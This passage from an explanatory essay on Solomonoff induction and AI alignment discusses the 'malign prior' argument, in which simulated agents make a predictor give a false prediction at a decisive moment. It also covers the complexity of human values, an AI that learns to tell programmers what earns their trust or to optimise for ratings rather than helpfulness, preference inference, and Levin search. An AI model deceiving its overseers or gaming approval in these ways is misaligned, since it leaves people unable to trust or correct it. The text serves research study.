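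Müller applies this to a puzzle about Boltzmann brains. Some cosmological models predict that random fluctuations will produce far more short-lived brains with false memories than there are ordinary observers. If you are equally likely to be any observer with your memories, you should expect to be one of these brains and to vanish in a moment. In Müller's theory, the number of copies of an observer doesn't matter, because the probability of the observer's next state depends only on its present state.

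Müller presents the theory as a proof of principle and says it will not help anyone find a quantum theory of gravity. The theory explains why the world looks regular by making induction the basic law, so it won't persuade someone who wants to know why induction works. It does remove the need for separate bits to locate the observer, because it has no universe in which the observer must be located.

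### What this means for a learner

One of M's many hypotheses combines a program for the universe with a program that locates the camera in it. By the regret bound, the combined length of the two programs limits the total extra log loss M incurs from starting without the laws or the camera's location, however many observations it predicts. Chance events keep adding loss, because even a predictor given all of physics would lose a bit on every fair coin flip.

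Suppose it takes 16,000 bits to describe the laws, 1,000 to describe the initial state, and 3,000 to describe the camera's location and how it works. The last two numbers are invented. The camera sends 1,000 bits per second, of which 999 follow from the laws and the earlier data, and one comes from a fair quantum coin.

| Time | Bits received | Loss from not knowing laws, initial state and place (at most) | Loss from chance events | Total loss per bit received (at most) |
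|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 3.6 million | 20,000 | 3,600 | 0.0066 |
| One day | 86.4 million | 20,000 | 86,400 | 0.0012 |
| One year | 31.5 billion | 20,000 | 31.5 million | 0.0010 |

The chance events take more bits to describe than everything else after 20,000 seconds, or about five and a half hours. A real camera would probably reach that point much sooner, because its electronic noise makes far more than one bit in a thousand unpredictable.

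M could take much longer to learn all of physics than the twenty seconds in which the camera sends 20,000 bits. The bound doesn't restrict when M loses those bits, and a camera pointed at a wall provides hardly any evidence about quarks. Shorter hypotheses will dominate at first. Suppose a 2,000-bit rule of thumb, such as "the next picture will look like the last one, with these small changes", loses 5 bits per second more than the full physics does. The physics program is 18,000 bits longer, so it takes an hour to catch up. If the rule of thumb lost only one extra bit per day, it would stay ahead for about fifty years.

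Jürgen Schmidhuber has suggested that quantum events only look random and that a short program generates them. If so, that program is among M's hypotheses, and the loss from quantum events would stop growing once M had learned it. Nobody has found such a program so far, but Hutter notes that finding one would let us predict every quantum event and would shorten our best theory enormously.

### Could simulated agents influence the prior?

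Short programs can describe universes besides ours. In 2016, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that inhabitants of those universes could take control of M's predictions. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out the argument in detail.

Suppose we use M to predict what a person will type next. One program that fits the data simulates the person and the room. Another simulates the whole universe from its beginning and then picks out what is typed on the keyboard. The second may well be shorter, since the universe probably began in a simpler state than the room is in now. A third program simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants are simulating ours, and outputs what they write down about the keyboard.

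This third program could be short. Xu uses the Game of Life as an example, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. He guesses that the rule takes about 6 bytes, a starting pattern that eventually leads to intelligent life takes 8, and an instruction to read one particular cell at regular intervals takes 2. To be safe, he allows a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes, or 80 to 8,000 bits.

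The inhabitants might then reason that a program for their universe has a high weight in the Solomonoff prior, because their universe has simple laws. Anyone elsewhere who uses that prior would therefore give some weight to whatever appears in certain easily described places in the inhabitants' universe. If the inhabitants simulated such a user and wrote the user's data in those places, their program would keep its weight as the data came in. Just before the user made an important decision, the inhabitants could write a false prediction that serves their own aims.

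The inhabitants and their plan to deceive arise as the simulation runs, so the program doesn't have to contain a description of either. A program whose predictions are honest at first and dishonest later therefore need not be longer than one whose predictions stay honest.

#### Why would they beat the honest program?

The honest program needs bits to specify the laws of our universe and the location of our keyboard. The inhabitants can save some of the location bits because they only care about places where someone is using the prior to make an important decision. Xu guesses that one universe in a million to one in a billion uses a version of the prior that favours their universe, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Concentrating on those cases gains them a factor of 10^9 to 10^12, which saves 30 to 40 bits.

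Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, quotes Wei Dai's version of the argument, in which both universes have the same laws and differ only in how they began. The laws therefore take the same number of bits in both programs. If the other universe runs a trillion simulations of ours, and pointing to any one of them takes no more bits than pointing to the real planet, the simulations together outweigh the real planet by a factor of a trillion. Wyeth concludes that the argument depends on whether describing the other universe takes more bits than describing the location of our planet.

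Nobody knows. Xu's range for the other universe is thousands of bits wide, and estimates for our own laws vary even more. That uncertainty could easily outweigh an advantage of 40 bits. Wei Dai's version avoids part of this problem by using the same laws twice, but it requires that civilisations commonly want to run such simulations and have the resources to do so.

#### Could they carry out the plan?

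*Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (nostalgebraist, 2024) objects that the prior is uncomputable, so the inhabitants, who are part of a computation, can't use it or exactly simulate anyone who does. A commenter on the post replies that they may not need to, because one can often understand an algorithm well enough to exploit it with much less computation than running it would take. Real decisions in our universe would also rest on an approximation of the prior, so the argument has to show that the approximation has the same weakness.

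Another difficulty is that a universe's inhabitants cannot tell which of its cells an outside program is reading. The simplest choice would be to read from the first moment, long before any life exists. Xu reports Christiano's reply that the honest program has a similar problem, since a keyboard on Earth is also a late and awkward place to read from. The other program only has to be short relative to its rivals. The inhabitants could also write the same message in many places at once.

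M's regret bound offers some protection. If the honest program is 20,000 bits long, M's total extra loss is at most about 20,000 bits, whatever the simulators do, and a simulation that makes a definite false prediction permanently loses all its weight. One side of a debate in the comments on Wyeth's post made this argument, and the other pointed out that a simulation could still predict correctly for years and then make its one false prediction at the worst moment.

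Wyeth thinks the danger declines with time. To intervene at a particular moment, a program has to specify that moment, and only a few moments have short descriptions. As those few pass without an intervention, the predictor learns that it isn't in a simulation of this kind, though he concedes that this could take many years. He says the argument also requires that life evolve early in the other universe, and that its inhabitants have enormous computing power and care about influencing universes they can never visit. He still considers the argument possible, but guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

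Xu suggests choosing the universal machine based on precise details of our history, so that the simulators would have to reproduce those details before they knew which version of the prior we were using. He also considers priors that penalise running time, because the simulators' universe must run for a very long time before it outputs anything useful.

Vanessa Kosoy, in a review posted under Xu's essay, argues instead that the problem affects any sufficiently powerful learner that prefers simple explanations and tries to explain its own stream of data. Such a learner must explain why its data come from this particular sensor, and "someone is simulating this sensor" can be a shorter explanation than a set of coordinates. Wyeth traces the weakness to the same source. M has no built-in assumption that it is running on a computer in the world it predicts, so before any data arrive, the inside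 of a star is as plausible a source as a robot's camera. A predictor with that assumption built in would need fewer bits to locate its camera, which would remove some or all of the simulators' advantage.

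## How many bits does it take to describe human values?

Nobody has measured the description length of human values. Estimates run from a few tens of thousands of bits to several trillion, depending on how much computing the reader of the description can do and how much the reader already knows. A short program such as M can learn a great deal about people from data, but a system built on such a program would not necessarily share their values.

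### The complexity-of-value thesis

AI safety researchers use the name "complexity of value" for the claim that human values have no short description. In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky imagines programmers who must finish writing an AI before it can look at any humans. The AI's goals would have to contain a lot of data for it to do the right things. Any goal that fits in a few lines of code would lead it to do something unacceptable.

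Yudkowsky supports this with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake, which includes life, health, pleasure, truth, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. Someone could try to shorten the list by arguing, for example, that freedom matters only because it makes people happy. Yudkowsky tests this kind of argument by looking for other ways to produce happiness. A powerful system that aimed only at happiness would find more effective methods than freedom, such as filling the world with brains fixed at maximum pleasure. Most people would object to that, so freedom must matter to them for some other reason too.

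The items on the list also need long definitions. Suppose we ask an AI for worthwhile happiness. It proposes a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. We explain further, and it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre. We explain again, and it proposes a person in a convincing simulation. We say that relationships should be with real people, and it asks what makes a relationship good. Each of our explanations adds a fact that the AI couldn't have derived from the earlier ones.

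*Underestimating complexity of value because goodness feels like a simple property* suggests why the complexity of human values is easy to overlook. The brain works out how good something is, but we experience only the result, as a single simple feeling, much as we recognise a face without knowing how.

#### Could a short rule generate all of it?

A long list can still have a short description, as the digits of π do. Yudkowsky argues that such lists are rare, because programs of 990 bytes or less can produce fewer than one in 2^79 of all 1,000-byte strings. He concludes that we should expect clever attempts to compress human values to fail.

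The count is correct, but it treats human values as a string picked at random. The same count applies to a 1,000-byte table of planetary positions, even though that table has a short description. A better reason to expect complexity is that evolution built human motives piece by piece, for many purposes, and nothing forced those motives to follow one rule.

Contributors to LessWrong, the online forum where much of this debate took place, have also objected that people might discard many of their apparent values if they thought about them for long enough. For example, someone who gets bored easily may, on reflection, see no reason to want a future in which people get bored. The values that remain could be simple, at least for some people.

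Even simple-sounding moral theories leave a lot open. Under utilitarianism, the goal is to maximise wellbeing, but an AI's instructions would have to specify whether to maximise the total or the average, whether two identical copies of a happy mind count twice, and how to compare infinitely large worlds. They would also have to define which physical processes are pleasures, or the AI might treat storing a bigger number in a computer's memory as making the computer happier. Settling the first few questions might take only a few bits, but nobody knows how long a definition of pleasure would be. The thesis is therefore well supported as a warning about any short goal someone could write today, but less certain as a claim about what people would want after unlimited reflection.

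#### How much do small errors matter?

Yudkowsky adds that values are fragile. An AI that has 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte description of human values might achieve none of the value instead of 95 percent of it. For example, it could learn everything about a good life except that somebody has to be conscious to live it. He has compared this with dialling a phone number, where getting nine of the ten digits right doesn't connect you to someone who is 90 percent like your friend.

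The comparison assumes that every part of the description is essential. In medicine or child-rearing, most errors are minor, like misremembering an obscure footnote, but a few are disastrous. A doctor who believes that strychnine cures colds is dangerous, however much else the doctor knows. So the damage depends on which 50 bytes are missing. It also depends on how forcefully the AI pursues its goal, because two slightly different goals may lead to the same ordinary actions but very different extreme ones.

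Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* discusses a related view, that only a narrow range of futures achieve most of the value of the best possible ones. This view is about how good outcomes are, and it doesn't settle how many bits it takes to specify those futures, because a narrow range can have a short description, such as "the numbers within a billionth of one half".

#### Complex values and complex outcomes

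Complex values don't have to produce a complex future. In another argument from LessWrong, an alien has all the values of a typical human, plus an overriding desire to fill the universe with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. While he lacks the means to do this, he behaves like anyone else. If he passed his values on to a superintelligent AI, the universe would become very uniform, even though his values take more bits to describe than ours.

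Something similar could be true of people. One planet's resources might fully satisfy most human desires, and only a few desires might keep growing with the resources of a galaxy. Those few would then determine most of the distant future, and an AI that had only those might achieve nearly everything people want. This works only if the values add up. If pleasure counted for nothing without friendship, for example, the AI would also need to know about friendship.

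A simple goal can also lead to a complex outcome. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips might build an elaborate civilisation of machines to do it.

### What have people estimated?

The available figures measure things related to values. The simplest is the size of the human genome, which *How Complex Are Individual Differences?* gives as about 3 billion base pairs. Each base pair is one of four possible letters, which takes 2 bits to record, so the genome is about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, before compression. This covers everything people inherit through their DNA, including the structure of the liver. Much of the genome probably has no effect on values, so the relevant part could be ten or a hundred times smaller. But the genome leaves out everything people learn.

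Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research estimated in 1986 how much people remember. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) explains his method. Landauer analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to music, and later took sensitive tests such as multiple-choice questions. He compared their scores with those of people who had never seen the material to estimate how much they had retained, then divided that amount by the study time. The result was about two bits per second for every kind of material.

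Seventy years of waking life last about 1.5 billion seconds, which gives 3 billion bits at that rate. Landauer allowed for forgetting and estimated about 1.4 billion. Merkle considers the estimate reliable only to within a factor of ten, and notes that it omits skills such as riding a bicycle. The estimate also counts every face and telephone number a person remembers, most of which have nothing to do with values.

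Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, estimated how much information an adult English speaker has learned about the language. Their best guess is 12.5 million bits, within a range of 0.8 to 41 million. Grammar accounts for only about 700 bits, which they estimated by counting the possible ways to group the words in each of 111 textbook sentences with different structures. Word meanings take 12 million bits, assuming a speaker knows 40,000 words and idioms and needs 300 bits for each meaning. Reading a statement of human values requires much of this vocabulary, but a reader can know what "fair" means without wanting to be fair.

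A more direct guess, also from LessWrong, is that human values take between 10^8 and 10^12 bytes to describe. The low end, roughly 100 megabytes, is the size of ten thick books on zookeeping and ten on veterinary medicine, which might be enough for a capable AI to look after one species of zoo animal. The high end corresponds to a hundred illustrated 1,000-page books on each of a hundred subjects, such as medicine, psychology and ecology. Most of that text would explain how to keep people healthy and content. An AI needs this knowledge to satisfy human values but could learn it as ordinary fact, so the range probably overstates the length of the values themselves.

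| Quantity | Approximate bits | Relation to human values |
|---|---|---|
| Human genome, uncompressed | 6 × 10^9 | Includes inherited motives, along with the rest of the body |
| What one person remembers (Landauer) | 10^9 | Includes learned values, along with all other memories |
| Knowledge of one language (Mollica and Piantadosi) | 10^7 | Supplies the vocabulary for stating values |
| Books on how to look after people | 10^9 to 10^13 | Combines values with practical knowledge |

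### How the answer depends on computing power

With unlimited computing power, a program could simulate the universe, find the humans in it and work out what they value. If Hutter's guess about the length of the laws of physics is roughly right, the simulation and a pointer to the humans might take about 20,000 bits. The program would also need a routine that takes a simulated person and outputs a statement of that person's values, and nobody knows how to write one.

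Yudkowsky accepts that a very short program of this type may exist. It might run one evolutionary history after another and discard a hundred billion intelligent species before reaching one that resembles ours. Picking one species out of a hundred billion takes only 37 bits. Picking out exactly our species could take far more, because the human genome contains the results of billions of years of chance mutations. The program would also need an impossible amount of computing, and it would create and destroy vast numbers of thinking beings. Yudkowsky limits his thesis to methods that are practical and morally acceptable, so such a program doesn't refute it.

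For a real learner, a more useful measure is time-bounded description length, the length of the shortest program that outputs something within a stated number of steps. Tightening the limit can increase this length but never reduce it. A computer that can simulate a universe doesn't need to be given the human genome, because it can rerun evolution. A weaker computer that can simulate only bodies and societies needs the genome, which takes up to 6 billion bits, and some information about people's environment. A computer that can do neither needs a direct description of what people enjoy, what harms them, and how they weigh one against the other.

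The same reasoning applies to a single brain. The genome might set up a fairly simple system of rewards, such as pleasure in food and company, but a person's values needn't be equally simple, because they also depend on decades of experience. To recover the values from the reward system, someone would have to replay those experiences through the same learning process.

### What if the reader already has humanity's writings?

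A description can be much shorter if the reader already has related information. The relative description length of x given y, written K(x | y), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when it receives y as input. For example, one person's genome takes up to about a gigabyte to store on its own. *How Complex Are Individual Differences?* reports that a person's differences from a reference genome take about 125 megabytes to store with one method, and possibly only a few megabytes with better ones.

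The total length is still there, because

K(x) ≤ K(y) + K(x | y) + a few bits.

If a full description of human values is long, but the description is short given humanity's writings, then the writings must contain most of the information. An AI developer would not have to specify that information from scratch, since the writings already exist. Mollica and Piantadosi's figure of 300 bits per word is also relative, because it counts the bits needed to locate a meaning in a space of possible meanings that the learner already has.

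A thought experiment in a LessWrong post illustrates this saving. Human explorers find a planet whose intelligent species has died out, leaving its libraries, videos and online discussions intact. The explorers can recreate the species from its genetic material, but would have to raise the first generation of children themselves. Their instincts about these children would often be wrong, but they could read the aliens' parenting books, train a language model on the aliens' discussion forums and ask it how a child would react to a planned rule. The children could also complain once they learned to talk. The post predicts that the explorers would make mistakes but still do better than abusive alien parents.

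The example supports the claim that a reader of the libraries could learn most of what it needs to know. But the explorers in the example also want the children to do well and will act on their complaints. An AI with access to humanity's writings would have the same information but might not share that aim.

Yudkowsky worries that examples of good and bad outcomes may not cover every distinction that matters. If they leave 50 bytes of the goal's description undetermined, 2^400 goals still fit all the examples.

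### Why doesn't a good predictor acquire good goals?

M can start with no knowledge of the world because hypotheses that predict badly lose weight as observations come in. A goal makes no predictions, so observations can't correct it in this way. Two systems could have identical copies of a good predictor, with one using its predictions to cure diseases and the other to make paperclips. Their log loss would be the same on any data, and learning more about the world would make both more effective.

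Yudkowsky similarly thinks that finding out facts has a simple core and that ethics has no comparable one. For facts, the core is to prefer hypotheses that are simple and fit the evidence. Natural selection favoured humans who could find fruit trees and recognise poisonous snakes, and the resulting abilities were general enough for their descendants to discover general relativity. Because ethics lacks such a core, an AI that behaves well on a small but varied set of moral problems may fail on the next one if that problem depends on a value the earlier ones didn't involve.

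In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) bases a forecast on this contrast. He expects that AI systems will at some point start working very well in areas far beyond their training, which he calls a "sharp left turn". He thinks their alignment, meaning that they pursue the goals their makers intended, will not carry over to those areas.

Training can correct a goal to some extent, so the contrast is not absolute. Developers can reward behaviour that people approve of, and this changes what a system does. But the correction extends only as far as the people judging the behaviour can tell good outcomes from bad ones. A system whose goal is to help people and one whose goal is high ratings will receive the same ratings wherever helping earns high ratings. Yudkowsky adds that we should be suspicious of an AI whose moral answers seem too good for its training, because it may have learned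 to say whatever makes its programmers trust it.

### Is only a pointer missing?

People praise and complain, write laws, apologise and argue about fairness. Without a model of what people care about, a predictor of human writing would lose bits on all of this. The reply to Yudkowsky is that a good predictor must therefore already contain such a model, so its makers don't have to supply the long description he worries about and only have to connect the model to the system's goals. If the predictor stores a trillion bits, an address for any one of them takes 40 bits.

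A stronger version holds that alignment will generalise further than capabilities. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* contrasts this position with Soares's. It traces the disagreement partly to different assumptions about how much AIs will act on their own and how much people will supervise them, and reaches a mostly pessimistic conclusion.

One reply is that choosing the pointer is the hard part. A good predictor has to model what people do, what they say they want, what they say to impress others, what a paid rater will approve, and what someone would endorse after careful thought. Suppose there are a thousand such candidates for "human values". Naming one takes only about ten bits, but better prediction can't supply those bits, because the predictor needs all thousand models to predict well. Many of the candidates also agree on ordinary examples and differ only in unusual cases, where nobody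 has yet checked them. A short description can still be hard to find. The six-digit combination to a safe takes only 20 bits to write down but is hard to guess, and a thief can at least test each guess by trying the door.

So if a short pointer exists, the information is available, which is a substantial advantage over writing it all by hand. But people might still be unable to find the right pointer, or to recognise it if they found it.

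### Can simplicity separate preferences from errors?

One way to look for the right pointer is to infer what people want from what they do, but people make errors. Someone who loses at chess may have wanted to win and played badly, or may have lost on purpose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether we can tell such cases apart by favoring simple explanations.

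This model describes a person with three objects. The policy, π, states what the person would do in every possible situation. The reward function, R, gives a number to each action in each situation and represents what the person wants. The planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) fits the person if applying the planner to the reward function produces the person's policy, written p(R) = π.

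To separate their problem from the problem of prediction, they assume that the observer already knows π perfectly. Even then, every reward function fits, because for any R there is a planner that ignores R and outputs π. An observer who takes simplicity into account might hope to exclude such contrived pairs. But at least three of them are very simple:

1. The person wants nothing, and the planner outputs π regardless.
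2. The person wants only to follow π, and the planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
3. The person wants only to avoid following π, and the planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The proof that these pairs are nearly as short as possible takes two steps. Any pair that fits gives us π, since we only have to apply the planner to the reward function, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of π. And each pair on the list consists of π plus a short fixed routine, so none of them is much longer. (As before, this assumes that nobody has rigged the programming language.)

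Armstrong and Mindermann also prove that simplicity can't reliably determine the sign of a reward function. If every reward in the true pair is reversed, and the planner reverses the rewards again before using them, the behaviour is unchanged and the description is only slightly longer, if at all. But under the reversed pair, the person wants the exact opposite of what they actually want, so an AI that adopted the reversed reward function would work against them in everything.

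Their poker example shows how this can happen. Alice has a very strong hand that only four tens would beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and she calls. Perhaps she wants his money and has worked out that four tens are unlikely. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and takes his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites, and both fit what she did. Looking at the steps of her reasoning might show which one she has, but only if we already know what the parts of her reasoning stand for.

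Counting running time as well as length doesn't remove the problem. The planner that ignores rewards takes no longer to run than π, so it stays near the top. The other two pairs also stay near the top if the planner can read the program for the reward function and skip the unnecessary steps.

#### Is the true pair really more complicated?

These results show that the wrong pairs are simple. They don't show that the right one is complicated, which Armstrong and Mindermann state only as a conjecture. A standard identity in the theory of description length shows what is at stake. Up to a fixed number of bits,

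K(p, R) = K(π) + K(p, R | π*),

where π* is the shortest program for the policy. The last term is the number of extra bits needed to recover the planner and the reward function from that program. For the three contrived pairs it is very small. The conjecture is that for any pair people would accept as reasonable, it is large.

They give several arguments for this. A reasonable pair must say how strong each bias is in each situation, such as how far an irrelevant number will change what someone offers for a box of chocolates. People also disagree about which behaviour is irrational, across cultures and within them, and the same person may change their mind if the questions come in a different order. Choosing one set of judgements therefore adds information that the behaviour doesn't contain. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule without finding one.

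A critic on LessWrong replied that the last term could still be close to zero. If people have something like a planner and a reward function, the shortest program for their behaviour may work by applying one to the other. The contrived pairs would then contain the true pair, and a search from shortest to longest would reach the true pair first. The true pair's complexity doesn't undermine this argument, because the behaviour is complicated too.

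The critic also argued that the same reasoning would make simplicity useless in physics, a conclusion few people draw. We can split the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions, and some of these splits are also contrived, such as empty initial conditions with a "law" that lists everything that ever happens.

There are two good answers to the comparison. First, a contrived split does no harm in prediction. M can give weight to a doubly reversed theory without changing its forecasts, because M uses only the theory's predictions. But someone inferring values uses the reward function without the rest of the pair, so a reversal that had no effect on the predictions gives them the opposite values. Second, physics may really work by applying fixed laws to a state, while a brain may have no component that corresponds to a reward function. The critic concedes much of this and suspects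 that simplicity is insufficient after all. If the shortest description of a brain has many interacting parts, people will still have to argue about which parts are preferences and which are mistakes.

Armstrong takes that view further in a later post, *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*. He distinguishes between treating people as having preferences to predict their behavior and doing so to find out which preferences to satisfy. An account of someone's preferences that predicts their behavior well may not show which preferences to satisfy. He regards the division into planner and reward as a way of looking at a person rather than a natural fact about them.

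Simplicity still seems to have some role. Suppose a man says he cares about the poor but gives only when others are watching, and to charities that do little good. We could explain this by sincere concern and a long list of special errors, or by a wish to look generous. Most people would choose the second because it is simpler. But they choose from a few motives they already consider plausible for a human being, which don't include wanting nothing at all.

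Armstrong and Mindermann call such background beliefs "normative assumptions", and infer that people share some of them because their judgements about one another often agree. How many bits these assumptions take is unknown. Armstrong notes that two bits would exclude the three contrived pairs, but others nearly as bad would replace them, and excluding those would take more information. He also says that dividing behaviour into preferences and errors is simple for anyone who has the ordinary human understanding of other minds, and complex for anyone without it. In terms of relative description length, the division takes few extra bits given that understanding and many given behaviour alone. An AI trained on human writing has plenty of evidence about how people understand one another, including evidence that they often disagree about who is making a mistake.

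## What does it cost to search for the right program?

The regret bound limits M's prediction errors, but not its computing time. If a 40-bit program generates the data, M loses at most about 40 bits before it predicts the data well. Finding that program by trying candidates may take 2^40 trials, or about a trillion. Each extra bit in the program adds about one bit to M's maximum loss but doubles the search time.

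### Levin's universal search

Suppose two methods might solve a problem and we don't know which is faster. If we run them side by side and split the computer's time equally between them, we get the answer in at most twice the time the faster method needs alone. In 1973 Levin extended this idea to all programs at once.

Levin's search needs a quick way to check a proposed answer. Factoring a large number is a suitable problem, because the factors can be checked by multiplying them. Each program p receives a share 2^(−|p|) of the running time, which is also its weight in the Solomonoff prior. By Kraft's inequality, the shares add up to at most one. If some k-bit program finds the answer in t steps, the search finds it in about 2^k × t steps. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, points out that t has to include the time for checking, since most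 candidates will print something wrong.

A computer can carry out the search in phases. In phase i, it runs every program p of up to i bits for 2^(i − |p|) steps. In phase 10, for example, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and a 10-bit program gets one. Each phase takes about as long as all the earlier ones together, so restarting the programs in each phase only doubles the total time.

Solomonoff explained why these shares make sense by describing a gambling house. Every bet has the same prize, but prices and chances of winning differ, and a gambler can make each bet only once. The cheapest way to win, on average, is to make the bets in order, from the highest probability of winning per dollar to the lowest. A one-in-a-thousand chance for $1 is a better first bet than a one-in-a-hundred chance for $50. In a search, the time needed to test a program takes the place of the price of a bet. A program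 ten bits longer than another should therefore go first only if testing it is at least a thousand times faster.

Solomonoff proved that if a solution has probability P and takes time t to test, the search takes less than 2t/P. If the probabilities contain everything we know about the problem, no other method is more than twice as fast. He warned that this does not solve most of artificial intelligence, because someone still has to put the knowledge into the probabilities.

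### How far can blind search go?

The factor 2^k is the same for every instance of a problem, so Levin search is slower than the best factoring program by the same multiple, however large the numbers are. Theorists who study how running times grow with the size of the input therefore call Levin search optimal. But 2^k can be enormous. If a 40-bit program solves the problem in one second, the search may take 35,000 years.

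Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* calculates a physical limit on any search. A physical system's energy limits how quickly it can change from one distinct state to another, and so how many elementary operations it can perform per second. Lloyd applied this limit to all the matter in the observable universe, multiplied by the universe's age, and found that the universe can have performed at most about 10^120 operations since the Big Bang.

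Lloyd's estimate for the universe is about 2^399 operations. If the whole universe had been running Levin search from the start, and each candidate took a single step, the search would by now have reached programs of about 400 bits, the length of fifty letters of plain text. If the right program needed 10^20 steps, the limit would be about 332 bits. Lloyd's generous estimate for all the computers built by 2001 is about 10^31 operations, enough to find a 73-bit program that runs for a billion steps.

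Future hardware won't extend the search much, because a computer a thousand times faster can only search programs ten bits longer. In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, Schmidhuber estimates that a computer with the mass of the Sun, working at the physical limit, might take a minute to find a new 200-bit program that runs for 10^20 steps. He expects 300-bit programs of this kind to remain out of reach for centuries.

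In *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, Trevisan (2010) asks whether a cleverer search could avoid the exponential factor, so that the running time grows only like a power of the program's length. For a search as general as Levin's, this would mean that P equals NP, which most computer scientists consider false. Every answer y has a program that contains y and prints it. This program is only slightly longer than y and runs very quickly, so the improved search would quickly find the answer to any problem whose answers are short and quick to check.

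### A prior that penalises slow programs

Levin search reaches programs roughly in order of their length plus the logarithm of their running time. Levin made this sum into a measure of complexity:

Kt(x) = the minimum of |p| + log₂ t(p, x) over all programs p that print x,

where t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to print x. Doubling the running time counts for as much as adding one bit to the program.

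Unlike K(x), Kt(x) is computable. The program that contains x and prints it gives an upper limit for the sum. Only finitely many combinations of program and running time have a sum below that limit, so a computer can try them all.

Schmidhuber used the same idea to define the speed prior, a computable alternative to M that makes slow hypotheses improbable. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, studied his prior and a variant of their own. In the variant, each program p that prints the data contributes 2^(−|p|)/t, its usual weight divided by its running time t. In Schmidhuber's prior, it contributes about 2^(−2|p|)/t, so length counts twice. The table compares two programs that print the same data.

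| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 100 bits | 110 bits |
| Running time | 2^30 steps (about a billion) | 2^10 steps (about a thousand) |
| Weight in M | 2^(−100) | 2^(−110) |
| Weight in the variant | 2^(−130) | 2^(−120) |
| Weight in Schmidhuber's prior | about 2^(−230) | about 2^(−230) |

M gives the shorter program a thousand times as much weight as the faster one, the variant does the reverse, and Schmidhuber's prior gives the two about equal weight.

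#### What does it gain?

The main advantage of Schmidhuber's prior is that we can tell when to stop searching, which is never possible with M. After phase k, everything the search could still find has a total weight of at most 2^(−k), so we can stop once that bound is small compared with the weight already found.

Filan and colleagues also proved the first general bounds on how well such priors predict. Suppose a 1,000-bit program prints the first n bits of a sequence in n² steps. The variant's total log loss is at most the program's length plus the logarithm of its running time. That bound is 1,000 + 40 = 1,040 bits after a million bits of the sequence, and 1,060 after a billion, while M's bound stays at about 1,000. If some program generates a sequence in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of n), the number of wrong guesses grows no faster than log n. This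 holds for both speed priors, although the bound for Schmidhuber's is about twice as large when the program is long.

If a program can calculate a random source's probabilities in polynomial time, the variant makes at most on the order of √(n log n) more wrong guesses over n predictions than a predictor that uses the source's true probabilities. The extra errors per prediction therefore tend to zero as n grows.

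Filan and colleagues could not prove this for Schmidhuber's prior, and they suspect it is false. A hypothesis about a fair coin must read one input bit for every toss, and Schmidhuber's prior counts each bit twice. Their proof method therefore allows one extra bit of loss per toss, which is no guarantee.

#### What does it cost?

Both speed priors are computable, but neither is practical. For n bits of data, the method that Filan and colleagues give for Schmidhuber's prior can take about 2^(2n) steps, which is about 10^60 steps for a hundred bits. For the variant, the time is doubly exponential, so one more bit of data can roughly square it.

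They also proved that no polynomial-time method can approximate either prior closely. By Putnam's diagonal argument, any polynomial-time method would be wrong at every step of some sequence that takes only polynomial time to generate. The speed priors make very few errors on such a sequence.

When a fast program generates the data, Schmidhuber's prior takes only polynomial time to compute. But the bound on that time includes a factor of at least 2^(2k), where k is the length of the generating program in bits. For a 100-bit program, this factor is at least about 10^60.

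In 1989, the computer scientist Vladimir Vovk described a predictor that runs in polynomial time. Its user must set limits in advance on how complex and how slow the source may be, and the predictor can fail on sources that slightly exceed them. The speed priors need no such limits, but they take much longer to compute.

### Does nature favour fast programs?

One objection to speed priors is that they assume something about the world without evidence. We have no obvious reason to expect that our computers can simulate natural processes quickly.

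The penalty grows only with the logarithm of the running time, so a hypothesis that runs a billion times slower loses only about 30 bits. Lloyd's 10^120 is also a lower bound on the number of operations a quantum computer would need to simulate the universe's history so far. If that many operations were enough, the variant's penalty would be about 399 bits, which is small compared with Hutter's guess of 16,000 bits for the laws of physics.

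The known general methods for simulating quantum mechanics on an ordinary computer take time that grows exponentially with the number of interacting particles. Under a speed prior based on such a computer, each extra particle could therefore halve the prior probability or reduce it further. The prior would then make it very improbable that quantum mechanics is exactly true of large systems, and nothing we know about physics supports that. Counting the steps of a quantum computer instead would remove this penalty, but the same problem could arise with some other process that is slow to simulate.

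A better defence drops the claim about nature. As with M, the hypotheses can be rival ways of predicting and need not be models of the source. An inequality from Filan and colleagues implies that the variant's regret relative to any polynomial-time predictor grows at most like log n, whatever process produced the data. If the true process is slow to compute but has fast approximations, as the weather does, the variant will do almost as well as the best of them.

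It may still miss patterns that only slow programs can exploit. A learner that has to answer quickly couldn't exploit them either, unless someone had done the slow computation in advance and stored the result.

### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Levin search multiplies the running time by 2^k and works only when answers are quick to check. Hutter found an algorithm that avoids both limitations by searching through proofs. It starts from a precise specification of a problem, such as a slow program that solves it, and runs three processes in parallel:

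1. The first process gets 10 percent of the time. It goes through all possible proofs in a formal system. Whenever it finds a proof that some program solves the same problem within a stated time bound, it adds that program and its bound to a list.
2. The second process also gets 10 percent. It works out what each bound on the list amounts to for the input at hand, and keeps track of the program with the lowest one.
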